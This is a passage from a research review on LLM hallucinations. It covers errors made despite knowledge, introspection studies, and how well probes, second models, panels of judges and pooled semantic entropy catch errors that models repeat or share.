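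Associated errors resemble right answers partly because the researchers selected them for depending heavily on the person's name, as right answers do. The researchers acknowledge this and point to similar results from disrupting other parts of the computation. But those parts belong to the same route from name to answer, so this evidence isn't fully independent. The results for page views and sample agreement are more convincing. The "associated" label also shows only that an answer depends on the name, not which association is responsible.

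### Not knowing, and erring despite knowing

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separate errors that a model makes because it lacks a fact from errors that it makes although it has the fact. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as follows:

1. The model answers a question six times, once at temperature 0 and five times at 0.5, after three worked examples.
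2. If all six answers are wrong, the fact counts as unknown. If all six are right, it counts as known. The researchers leave out everything in between.
3. The model answers the known questions again with a different prompt. A wrong answer now counts as an error despite knowledge.

The new prompts contained an instruction to be accurate, a request in the voice of some character, a story about two students that included typing errors, or several wrong answers to other questions. Llama 3.1 8B originally answered that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful. The models got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model and prompt, and the prompts with wrong answers caused the most errors. With the instruction to be accurate, the rate was 4% to 12%. Some of these errors may have occurred because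 that prompt had one worked example instead of three.

Adding an instruction to be factual corrected 9% to 51% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, but only about 1% to 3% of its errors from ignorance. This supports the distinction, but the selection of questions made a gap likely, because the model had just answered every question in the known group correctly six times. A probe that sorted answers into right answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance was about 50% accurate with the milder prompts and 60% to 70% accurate with the planted wrong answers, compared with 33% by chance.

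In a follow-up, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, used steering, which changes a model's activations while it answers. They calculated the average activations for right answers and for errors, and added a multiple of the difference:

new activations = old activations + α × (average for right answers − average for errors)

Steering adds no facts about the question at hand, so it should help only if the model already has the answer. On trivia questions, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, and 5% to 7% of the errors on facts the model supposedly didn't know. By the researchers' reasoning, the model must have known some of those facts.

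Six wrong answers are weak evidence of ignorance. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a definition and asked for the word. For a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21, so the six-answer test would have counted this error as ignorance. Yet the model picked "unilateralism" from four options in every order the researchers tried, and wrote it in 20 of 20 samples when told that the word began with u. Across six models, giving the correct first letter in English raised the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with trying again. The letter may help the model find a stored word or may just narrow the possibilities, and the researchers can't separate these explanations.

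Rewording a question is another way to look for hidden knowledge. Kim and colleagues grouped detectors by the signal they use, and those that read internal states did better on errors that no rewording could correct than on errors that some rewording could. These uncorrectable errors probably include many unassociated guesses, since the wrong answers can still vary, so the result may not conflict with the low scores on associated errors.

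### A true answer inside a false one

Davide and Collovà looked for the true answer inside Minerva-7B. For each of 25 facts, they put a falsehood into the prompt in five ways, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The model accepted the falsehood in 29 of the 125 prompts. They then used a Jacobian lens, a method that converts activations partway through the model into a ranking of words it might be about to output. In 25 of the 29 cases, the true answer ranked in the top ten in the later layers.

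The true answer ranked first in only five cases. A word may also reach the top ten just because it is related to the question, since the lens turned up several rival painters for a question about the *Mona Lisa*. The researchers don't report how often a related but wrong answer ranks as high. The sample is also narrow, because 18 of the 25 cases came from prompts that took the falsehood for granted while asking about something else, and every true answer had to be a single token. Most importantly, the prompts supplied the falsehoods, so the model had not invented these errors.

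An intervention gives somewhat stronger evidence. When the researchers removed the direction for the false answer from the activations, the model gave the right answer in 11 of the 25 cases and a worse answer in 3. Removing a random direction corrected none. So in nearly half the cases, the model had the true answer available even though it originally gave the false one.

### What a model can report about its errors

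A researcher can use a probe to get information from a model, but the model may be unable to put that information into words. Xia and colleagues let models reply that they knew a word but couldn't retrieve it, or that they didn't know it. These replies did not distinguish the words the models could recognize from those they couldn't. For example, after the researchers rejected the answer "isolationism", Qwen replied that it didn't know the word. Measurements of the models, such as output probabilities, could separate failures from successes but didn't reliably identify the kind of failure either.

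Models readily explain their mistakes once someone points them out. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models guessed which text a teenager had written, were told the answer, and then explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using the word "stereotype" or a related form in 68 of 114 explanations. It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six when it judged texts without this feedback. Such an explanation may be correct, but the model could have produced it by rereading the conversation, which an outsider could also do.

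*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. That seems too strong given the experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. With the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time.

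In another experiment, which bears more directly on the source of an error, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, and in the second case it was wrong about where the word came from. If hallucinations work similarly, a model might call an error accidental when it came from an unlucky random draw but intentional when the model's own associations favoured it, though Lindsey did not test this.

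It is also unclear how specific such a report can be. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) warns that models may detect only that something is unusual, because they can't reliably tell a change in their activations from a change in the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) counters that models may have access to their internal states but be confused about the source. For someone who wants to know why a model made an error, that confusion is nearly as bad as the model having no access.

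### Testing for a shared cause

No published study appears to test whether two specific errors share one internal cause, and the nearest evidence concerns groups of errors. In *HACK*, probes trained on errors that models made despite knowing the answer worked almost as well on a different type of prompt, although the two types of prompt shared only 29% to 47% of their errors. Simhi and colleagues infer that the mechanism is similar. But a probe that detected only low confidence might transfer just as well, and Orgad and colleagues found that output probabilities could account for most of the transfer they saw between tasks. Even errors with the same mechanism may have different causes, since two associated errors can use the same recall process but come from different associations.

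A direct test could start with two false claims, that Barack Obama was born in Chicago and that he went to high school there. The correct answer in both cases is Honolulu. Researchers would look for a change to the activations that corrects the first claim, then apply the same change to the second. If it corrected both but left unrelated errors alone, the two would probably share a cause. The change would have to weaken the link between Barack Obama and Chicago while leaving the model able to say, correctly, that Michelle Obama was born there. Simply suppressing the word "Chicago", as Davide and Collovà suppressed false answers, would prevent both errors whatever their cause.

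## Would a second model catch the repeated error?

If a model answers "baseball" every time someone asks for Masahito Noto's sport, drawing more samples from it won't reveal the mistake, but asking another model might. The other model could answer "football", which is right, or "tennis", which is wrong but still shows that at least one of the two models has the wrong sport. If it also answers "baseball", the models agree and nobody has a reason to check. A second model can therefore expose a repeated error without knowing the right answer, but only if it doesn't make the same error.

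### Two judges and one false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study a simple version of this problem, in which two models judge the same fixed list of claims. They call it false agreement when both models accept the same false claim. If one judge accepts a share p₁ of the false claims and the other accepts a share p₂, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

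The product p₁p₂ is the overlap we would expect if the judges made their errors independently. The remaining term is the extra overlap, which equals the correlation ρ between their errors times the standard deviations of both judges' errors.

Suppose one judge accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. The standard deviations of their errors are 0.30 and 0.22, so a correlation of 0.3 adds about 2 percentage points (0.3 × 0.30 × 0.22), raising the share that both accept to about 2.5%. That share can't exceed 5%, because the judges can't share more errors than the better one makes. Disagreement would expose 90% of the better judge's mistakes if the errors were independent, but only about half with a correlation of 0.3.

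Lower correlation isn't always an improvement. Suppose we replace the 5% judge with one that accepts 15% of false claims but has a correlation of only 0.15 with the other judge. False agreement rises from 2.5% to 3.1%, because the new judge's extra errors outweigh the benefit of the lower correlation.

### Claims and their opposites

This formula requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't. Each judge sees a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one is true, so we know that a judge that accepts both has made an error, even without knowing which claim is false. If both judges accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one.

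In the researchers' example, two judges review 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both judges also accept the true claim, so the test proves 6 shared errors. In the other 4, at least one judge rejects the true claim.

A judge that reverses a pair in this way passes every consistency check because it accepts one claim and rejects the other, as a correct judge would. Only someone who knows which claim is true can detect the reversal, so collecting more verdicts without that knowledge doesn't help. The test also doesn't give a useful upper limit on the rate of false agreement. If the two judges accepted a common claim in 90 of the 100 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 90%.

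A model that repeats an error is likely to be consistent about it. If it always says Noto plays baseball, it will probably accept "Noto plays baseball" and reject "Noto does not play baseball". Asking about both a claim and its negation is better suited to catching judges that say yes too readily or handle negation badly.

The claims also have to be real opposites, which rules out pairs such as "Noto plays baseball" and "Noto plays tennis".

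### What fifteen models shared

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of claims. They took each model's verdict from the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true and, separately, from a probe on its activations.

In their text answers, both models in a pair accepted 30.2% of false claims at the usual 50% cut-off for "Yes". Much of this agreement came from a general tendency to say yes. The researchers therefore raised the cut-off until each model accepted claims as often as its probe did, then split false agreement into the two parts of the formula.

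| Source of the verdict | Expected from independent errors | Added by correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probe | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Probes shared fewer errors than text answers because they made fewer errors. Their errors were no more independent than those in the text answers: the average correlation was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for text answers. The comparison favours the probes because the researchers had trained them on labelled claims, while the models that gave the text answers had no such training.

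Even with probes, a second model missed most of the errors. On average, two probes disagreed on 43% of the more accurate one's mistakes, or 39% with another type of probe.

It seems sensible to choose a second model from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues found that this reduced the correlation between errors but made little difference to false agreement:

| Type of probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
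|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Two of the five families had only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in mixed pairs, which made the mixed pairs look worse. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs. But individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so someone choosing a second model would learn much more by measuring how often particular pairs share errors than by checking who made the models.

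After the researchers corrected for the tendency to say yes, the test with opposite claims detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the dataset. For probes, the share ranged from 5% to 77% and was highest on simple factual statements, where there were few shared errors.

The researchers also trained a classifier to pick out the false claims among those that two probes had accepted. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 using both models' activations, but a classifier that used only one model's activations did just as well. Scores from ordinary truth probes did better, at 0.90. The classifier's AUROC fell to about 0.65 on datasets it hadn't seen in training. Shared errors therefore don't seem to produce a signal that is detectable only by comparing two models, and a more accurate probe is more useful than comparing models.

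All the claims in this study came from existing datasets. Gorbett and colleagues did not test one model judging what another has written, and they point out that errors may be more correlated in that case.

### How often two wrong models choose the same answer

A model can accept a false claim more easily than it can invent the same claim. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models that had to choose their own answers, using records from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions, and Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, the researchers kept only the questions that both got wrong, since two accurate models will often agree because they are right.

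On HELM, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

Two models can easily match more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If every model that didn't know the answer had a 70% chance of picking one wrong option, 20% of picking another and 10% of picking the last, two models would match 54% of the time even if they chose independently. So part of the 60% may come from the questions rather than from similarities in how developers build their models, though either cause makes a second model less likely to catch the error.

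Models from the same company matched more often, but accuracy had a stronger association with matching on HELM. Sharing a company was associated with 2.2 percentage points more matching, and a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy with about 5.5 points more. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the association with accuracy, because two accurate models would both be marked wrong for giving the same right answer. The association could also mean that as models improve, their remaining errors become more alike.

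Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Comparing their answers would therefore almost never have alerted a user to a question that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This made less accurate models look better than they were, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the key, because any mistake they shared with it counted as correct.

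### A vote on Colombian law

Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 four-option questions without web access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

This figure may not be comparable with the 60% on HELM. If it is the share of wrong models that chose the most popular wrong option, the chance level is well above a third. Two models guessing among three wrong options would average 67% by that measure, because the share is 50% even when they disagree. A question that only one model got wrong would count as 100%.

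The questions also account for some of the shared errors. All 15 models answered the same five questions incorrectly. In two of them, the right answer was "both" or "none", one referred to a document that the models didn't have, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed point of law.

A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote lost to Gemini partly because it gave Command R, which was right on 58%, the same weight. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model was right on about 75% of the questions, so someone who didn't know in advance which model was best would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is therefore too strong.

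Agreement between models was more closely related to similar ability than to a shared developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this comparison includes right answers, so two strong models will look similar even if their errors have little in common.

### Why another study found so little overlap

Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. This seems to conflict with the results above, but the studies count different things.

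| Study | Questions counted | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | One model repeats an error | The other model consistently makes the same error | 9.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Both models are wrong | Same choice among three wrong options | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Both models are wrong | Same choice, usually among nine wrong options | 42% |
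| Manrique and colleagues | At least one model is wrong | Same choice among three wrong options | 87% |

The same pair of models could have a high or a low rate of shared error, depending on how the rate is calculated. Suppose model A repeats an error on each of 100 questions, and model B answers 60 of them correctly. On 24 of the other 40, B gives the same wrong answer as A, so the models match on 60% of the questions both get wrong. If B gives that answer in every sample on only 10 of the 24, then B consistently makes the same error as A on 10% of the original 100 questions.

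In this example, a single answer from B would expose 76 of A's 100 errors, 60 by being right and 16 by being wrong in a different way. A low overlap like the one Tan and colleagues report therefore makes repeated errors easier to catch, even if two models that are both wrong often give the same answer. That overlap is probably close to a best case, however, because the second model was five times as large as the first.

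Two wrong models are less likely to match by luck on short open questions, like those Tan and colleagues used, because such questions allow many wrong answers. But models can share errors even without options to choose from. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found that they tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.64 to 0.67 after limiting the influence of extreme numbers. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike in their errors.

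Some studies count an overlap whenever two models hallucinate on the same question, even if their false answers differ. *HalluScore* (2026) measures overlap this way and reports 69.8% between two Qwen models, but often less than 35% between GPT-5 and other models. These figures overstate how many errors would go unnoticed, since two different false answers would reveal a problem.

### More judges, but few independent votes

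Adding a different model is at least better than asking the same one again. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), repeated verdicts from one model had an error correlation close to 1. The correlation between different models was lower but still substantial.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such correlations do to a whole panel. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction, the same labels that researchers use to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. The right label was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

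effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On another set of sentence pairs, the panel scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%. On the first set, when all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but Kohli calculates that nine independent judges who all agreed would almost never be wrong.

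These sentence pairs were unusually hard, because people disagreed moderately or strongly on two-thirds of them. When people split almost evenly, a model that sides with the minority hasn't clearly made an error. Answers such as "baseball" and "a professional baseball player" should be easier to compare. Still, if several models agree that two hallucinations are the same, their agreement is weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of models.

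Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model in a large group fails on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) ran 67 recent models on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%.

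When every model is wrong, neither a vote nor a system that picks one model's answer can be right. In practice, such systems also have trouble picking the right answer when one of the models gives it. In a test with 15 models, the best one answered 92.3% of questions correctly, and a perfect system for choosing among their answers would have reached 96.7%. On held-out questions, a system that Chen trained to choose a model for each question scored 90.6%, and the best model alone scored 90.1%.

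Multiple-choice questions can hide these shared failures, because when many models guess, one is likely to pick the right option by luck. When Chen gave models the GPQA science questions without the options, all of them failed on 12.7% of the questions. But the models may have given different wrong answers, in which case their disagreement could still serve as a warning.

### Disagreement as a warning

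Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, measure this disagreement by pooling samples from several models and calculating the semantic entropy of the pool. If one model answers "baseball" ten times, the entropy is zero. Adding ten answers of "football" from another model raises it to ln 2, or 0.69, so the repeated error no longer looks certain.

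The entropy would also be 0.69 if the original model had been right and the second model wrong. A weak second model can therefore cause false alarms on correct answers, so pooling helps only if it exposes enough errors to outweigh those false alarms.

The researchers formed teams from 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters and tested them on 11 sets of reasoning and general knowledge questions. Each team shared a budget of about 40 samples per question. For comparison, each member was also tested alone with the full budget. Among 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models, 92% had a higher AUROC than their best member.

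Teams outperformed their best member by only 1.8% on average, so a team whose best member had an AUROC of 0.80 would reach about 0.815. The average gain was 5.6% over a team's median member and 18.8% over its worst. Pooling therefore helps mainly when a user doesn't know which model to trust.

Teams did less well when their members were weak or unequal in ability. The share of teams that beat their best member was 81% among those chosen only for high average ability and 68% among those chosen only for similar ability. Teams of weaker models more often had a member that disagreed with a right answer.

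Strong models gained more from being paired, even though Kim and colleagues found more matching errors among accurate models. Till and colleagues suggest that strong models also repeat their own errors more, which leaves more for a second model to catch. If so, a second model can be useful even when it shares many of the errors.

All the answers in these tests were multiple-choice options or mathematical results, so software could compare them without a judge. Free text would be harder to compare, because a judge could mistake two models' different styles for disagreement.

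Hamidieh and colleagues tested a similar idea on longer text, using embeddings to measure similarity. Their score adds two measures. The first is how much a model's own samples differ from one another, and the second is how much less similar those samples are to other models' answers than to each other. When a model repeats an error, the first measure is close to zero, so any warning has to come from the second. Among the 5% of answers where a model's own samples varied least, the second measure was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

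The researchers compared two samples from each of five models with ten from one, so the total was the same. On SimpleQA, the score raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across five smaller models, the gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA but much smaller on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gain to questions with several acceptable answers. Another likely reason is that TruthfulQA is built around popular misconceptions, which several models may have learned from similar text.

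A second model can also help without writing its own answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, the second model reads the first model's answer and assigns a probability to each token. When asked what year the United States entered the Second World War, Llama 3 8B confidently answered "1942" instead of 1941. Qwen2.5-7B gave "1942" a low probability, which marked the answer as suspect.

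On MMLU, the exam questions, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The second model didn't need to be larger than the first. When Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-7B, a model of the same size, the AUROC was 0.90, while OLMo's own entropy was no better than guessing. The results were less consistent on trivia. In one test without supporting passages, a 1-billion-parameter Llama's own token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.85, while using Qwen to check its answers gave 0.74.

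Detectors that read activations are harder to share between models. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one model's activations and applied them to another's. The AUROC was 0.47 to 0.52, about the same as guessing. Combining probes on two models, as Tan and colleagues did, therefore requires training a probe for each.

None of these methods can distinguish rare knowledge from a lone mistake. If one of five models correctly answers that Noto plays football and the other four answer "baseball" because they learned it from the same faulty web page, a majority vote picks baseball. The correct answer raises the pooled entropy from zero to 0.50 if all five models contribute equally, but a lone wrong answer would raise it by the same amount.
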